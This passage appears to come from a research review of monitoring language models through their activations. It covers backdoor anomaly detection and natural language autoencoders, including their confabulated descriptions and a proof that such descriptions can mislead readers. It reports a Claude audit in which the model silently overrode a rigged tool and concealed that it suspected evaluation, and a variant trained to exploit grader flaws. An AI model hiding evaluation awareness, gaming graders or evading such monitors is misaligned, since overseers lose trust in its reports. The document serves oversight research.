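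Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, tested the method on images of jets, the sprays of particles that colliders produce. A plain autoencoder trained on complex jets had an AUROC of 0.39 at detecting simpler ones, and normalization raised this to 0.81. When the autoencoder was trained on the simpler jets and tested on complex ones, normalization barely changed the AUROC (0.895 to 0.904) and increased false alarms at strict thresholds, from 0.9% to 1.3% of normal jets when the threshold was set to catch 20% of the anomalies. Das and colleagues call sampling a significant bottleneck and found training considerably less stable on jets than on two-dimensional data. Both problems could be worse for activations, which have more dimensions than these 1,600-pixel images.

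### An experiment on activations

A direct test would start with a language model that contains a known backdoor and an otherwise identical copy without one. The normal set would be the backdoored model's activations on varied, harmless conversations, split into parts for training, setting thresholds and testing. The experimenters would fix the layer and the noise levels before looking at any anomalies. They would then score several abnormal sets separately:

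| Test set | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompts with a distinctive trigger word | whether the loss detects an easy backdoor |
| Prompts with a subtle trigger, such as a year or a fact about the user | whether it detects backdoors that other monitors missed |
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks | whether it detects harm without a backdoor |
| One word repeated many times | whether simple inputs score as too normal |
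| Normal activations blended or stretched along familiar directions | whether the denoiser reproduces them as autoencoders can |
| Harmless text in unfamiliar languages and formats | how many false alarms novelty causes |

The baselines would be PCA, an ordinary autoencoder, a normalized autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, all fitted to the same activations. A probe trained on labelled anomalies would show how much signal the activations contain. The experimenters should report AUROC and the share of each abnormal set detected at a 5% false positive rate.

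The most important control is the copy without the backdoor. The experimenters would train a second set of detectors on its activations and give it the same triggered prompts. If the loss rose equally on both models, the prompts' unusual wording would explain the rise. Luo and colleagues' suggestion would be right for that backdoor if the loss rose only on the backdoored model and detected the triggered prompts better than Mahalanobis distance did.

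## Natural language autoencoders: good reconstruction with false descriptions

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder whose code is a few short passages of English instead of a list of numbers. Anthropic published the work in May 2026 and released such autoencoders for several open models.

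Researchers read these passages to learn what a language model is processing. The main risk is that someone will take a low reconstruction error as proof that the description is true. A missed alarm is less of a concern because researchers don't use the error as an anomaly score.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The encoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The activation replaces the vector that would normally represent a placeholder token in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five passages totaling about 500 tokens.

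The decoder keeps only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns the decoder's activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The decoder never receives the original activation, so the reconstruction has to come from the text alone.

Training that began with plain copies of the model was unstable, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations, and the decoder to produce activations from the guesses. After that, both parts trained to reduce the reconstruction error

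loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation, rescaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The decoder learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to a low error more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it started with.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the initial training on Claude's guesses, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

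With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 500-token description can carry at most about 8,600 bits, while one activation of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model takes up 57,344 bits as 16-bit numbers. But as with quantization, the decoder can still produce abnormal activations despite this limit.

### Fraction of variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

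FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. This is the fraction of variance explained, the same measure used for sparse autoencoders, so 1 means perfect reconstruction. The initial training typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructions therefore lack 20% to 40% of the variance. The description may omit whatever the model represents in that part, which could be important because a small part of an activation can strongly affect what a model does. FVE is also an average over many activations from a single layer, so a high value doesn't guarantee that any particular activation was reconstructed well. It compares the original activations with their reconstructions, so it doesn't measure whether the description is accurate.

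### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response.

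In another case, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

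The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and marked the response as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The share of responses marked as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. More realistic prompts lowered this share or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from awareness raised or lowered it as expected.

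Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. But they argue that the tests don't establish that the model believes it is being evaluated, because the state could instead represent artificial wording or benchmark formatting and still respond to the same changes. The Russian case is stronger because the researchers found the faulty data itself.

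### False claims about the right subject

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each claim against the text Opus 4.6 had been reading. Many claims were false, a problem called confabulation. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and most false claims were related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

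Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description increased reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes and checking specific claims by other means.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one might expect it to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

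*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much reconstruction depends on the details in a description, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, which lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected the score, but masking their content words made it collapse.

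These findings make sense if the decoder mainly uses the theme. The wrong Korean king's name still indicates Korean history, so it helps reconstruction. Replacing it with another king's name makes little difference, but deleting it would remove a clue to the theme.

### The same reconstruction from different words

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. A description succeeds in training if it lets the decoder identify the right activation, and a false sentence can do that if the decoder has learned which activations usually accompany it.

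Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, turns this into a proof. Let V be the verbalizer and D the decoder, and let σ be any reversible rule that replaces each text with another, such as swapping "rewarded" and "penalized" everywhere. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the decoder undo it before reading. The reconstruction is then

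D(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = D(V(h))

which is the same as before. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the text now sees the opposite claim. No FVE, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. The proof doesn't imply that training produces such an NLA, and Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and readability may still be correlated in practice.

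Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, produced something close to this case by replacing Claude's initial guesses with implausible statements. After full training, 99.3% of the NLA's statements were still implausible. According to Denamganaï's summary of the results, this NLA's FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. The standard version wasn't reliable either, since the share of its statements judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

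A verbalizer and decoder could also develop a private code, in which false wording has a meaning that only the decoder has learned. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs of small NLAs trained on artificial data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in the Claude NLAs, where shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. The false claims in those descriptions are therefore probably not a private code.

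### More confabulation as reconstruction improves

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's training method on Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and Apertus, open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A separate language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into claims and checked whether the source text supported them. It also counted writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

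Unlike in the Claude NLAs, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The correlation between FVE and a confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index gives equal weight to writing defects, so it doesn't measure false claims alone, but the share of unsupported claims also rose. By the end of training, the source text contradicted or failed to support 78% to 84% of claims. For four NLAs released by Anthropic, the share was 76% to 93%.

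In one example, the source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three other names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they correctly convey that the text is giving someone's real name, and they share some letters with the right one.

Training increased the usable information in the descriptions along with the false detail. Using only a description, the DeepSeek model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

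A claim that the source text doesn't support can still describe the activation correctly. When Opus 4.6 reached the end of the first line of a couplet, its NLA described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", a word that hadn't appeared yet. A check against the source text could count this as unsupported, even though later experiments supported it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to invented names and quotations, which are claims about the text itself.

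### Details that squared error can't reward

Lek and colleagues point out that squared error ignores some of the information in a description. Suppose a description z is compatible with several activations, all of length 1, whose mean is μ. If the decoder outputs a vector u, also of length 1, its error on an activation h is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

where h · u is the cosine of the angle between them. Averaged over the compatible activations, this becomes 2 − 2(μ · u). The best choice of u points in the same direction as μ, which gives

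lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The error therefore depends only on the mean. Adding a detail that rules out some activations without changing the mean does not increase the reward.

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1).

| Description | Possible activations | Mean | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no information | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
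| "horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "right" | right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, but only "right or up" reduces the error.

Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the decoder a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The decoder has to remove the noise, much like the diffusion model that Luo and colleagues trained on activations. Suppose the true activation points right, (1, 0), but the noisy copy is equally close to right and up, (0, 1). Without a description, the decoder's best estimate is roughly (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves close to (1, 0) and the error falls almost to zero.

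The verbalizer's reward combines the decoder's errors over many noise levels. This approximates the likelihood of the activation given the description, so the reward depends on more than the mean. The table compares both methods, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Unsupported claims, squared error | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, squared error | Same questions, Flow-NLA |
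|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus, 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims on every model without making the descriptions much less informative, but most claims were still unsupported. The argument about the mean explains why some true details earn no reward, but not why false ones should become more common. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their new reward can still favour unsupported wording. They also warn that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

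### Telling a true account from a close rival

Descriptions with many false details might still help someone decide whether a particular statement is true. Denamganaï tested this in October 2026 with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, using about 95 real chatbot conversations for each. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. Various monitors had to rank the true account above the false versions, using either the conversation, the activation or the NLA's description of the activation.

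Some rivals are easy to reject without any evidence, perhaps because they sound odd. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with evidence from the wrong conversation and called the result its floor. The score is an AUROC, averaged over conversations, and the gain is

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that read Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615. The floor was 0.563, so it gained 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. The table gives results for Qwen. In the easier task, the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations. For the last column, Denamganaï paraphrased the true account so that monitors could not succeed by recognising its wording.

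| Monitor | Score against other conversations | Gain against close rivals | Gain after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the conversation | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA decoder comparing the description with each account | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The descriptions could identify the conversation but helped little in determining which detailed account of it was true. Results for Gemma were somewhat better, with a gain of about 25% for the language model reading the descriptions. The probe's small gain suggests the details were hard to extract from the activation itself, so the verbalizer may not be the only cause of the weak results.

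An auditor can already read the conversation, so descriptions are more useful if they reveal facts that the conversation doesn't. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and ran each question again without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could partly detect from Qwen's activations whether it had, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions, and did better on Gemma's, at 0.87 and 0.76. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

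This result comes from one token position per prompt, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. A description at another token might have mentioned the hint.

### Reconstruction of unfamiliar activations

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the released NLAs to fine-tuned versions of the models the NLAs were made for. They used 20 versions of each of four models, each version trained to conceal a secret word. The table shows the average change in FVE from the original model on the same prompts. The shift is the typical squared distance between an activation before and after fine-tuning, as a share of the normal variance.

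| Model | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret | Shift, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | +0.091 | +0.101 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | +0.045 | −0.019 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3, 27B | +0.048 | −0.045 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | −0.075 | −0.309 | 0.720 |

Reconstruction stayed good on Qwen and Gemma, even on prompts about the secret, where fine-tuning had moved the activations considerably. On Qwen, it was better than on the original model. Reconstruction was clearly worse on Llama, and on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, it was so poor that the NLA was no longer usable.

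A forum user who reproduced the method tested another kind of unfamiliar input by training an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5 and running it on activations from all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts. As a baseline, the user compared the decoder's output for one text's description with the activation from another text. This shuffled baseline shows how high the NLA could score by reproducing only what all activations in a layer have in common. Between layers 10 and 25, the real descriptions did clearly better than the shuffled ones. The reconstruction ranked among the ten best matches out of 500 more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. At layers 0, 1 and 27, the real descriptions did no better than the shuffled ones.

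It is less clear whether the descriptions stay accurate, because neither experiment measured how many claims about the unfamiliar activations were false. There is some evidence that the descriptions still capture themes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit known flaws in the model that graded it. They trained its NLA only on generic text, but the descriptions still mentioned these flaws. However, they had built the NLA from copies of the altered model, so it may have already contained information about the flaws.

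### The error as an anomaly score

Nobody seems to have published a test of an NLA's reconstruction error as an anomaly score. The results on fine-tuned models suggest it would be unreliable. On Qwen, the versions with a secret word had lower errors on average than the original, so a detector that flagged high errors would tend to rank the altered models as more normal. On Llama, it would tend to rank them correctly. These are averages over 20 prompts, and a proper test would need the errors of individual activations.

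An NLA's reconstruction error also can't show whether an activation is unusually strong, because the NLA rescales every activation to length 1 before passing it to the verbalizer. A monitor could record the original length separately with almost no extra computation.

Running the NLA takes much more compute. It writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor based on the NLA's reconstruction error could therefore check only a sample of the tokens of such a transcript, and would miss any anomaly that appeared only at tokens it didn't check.
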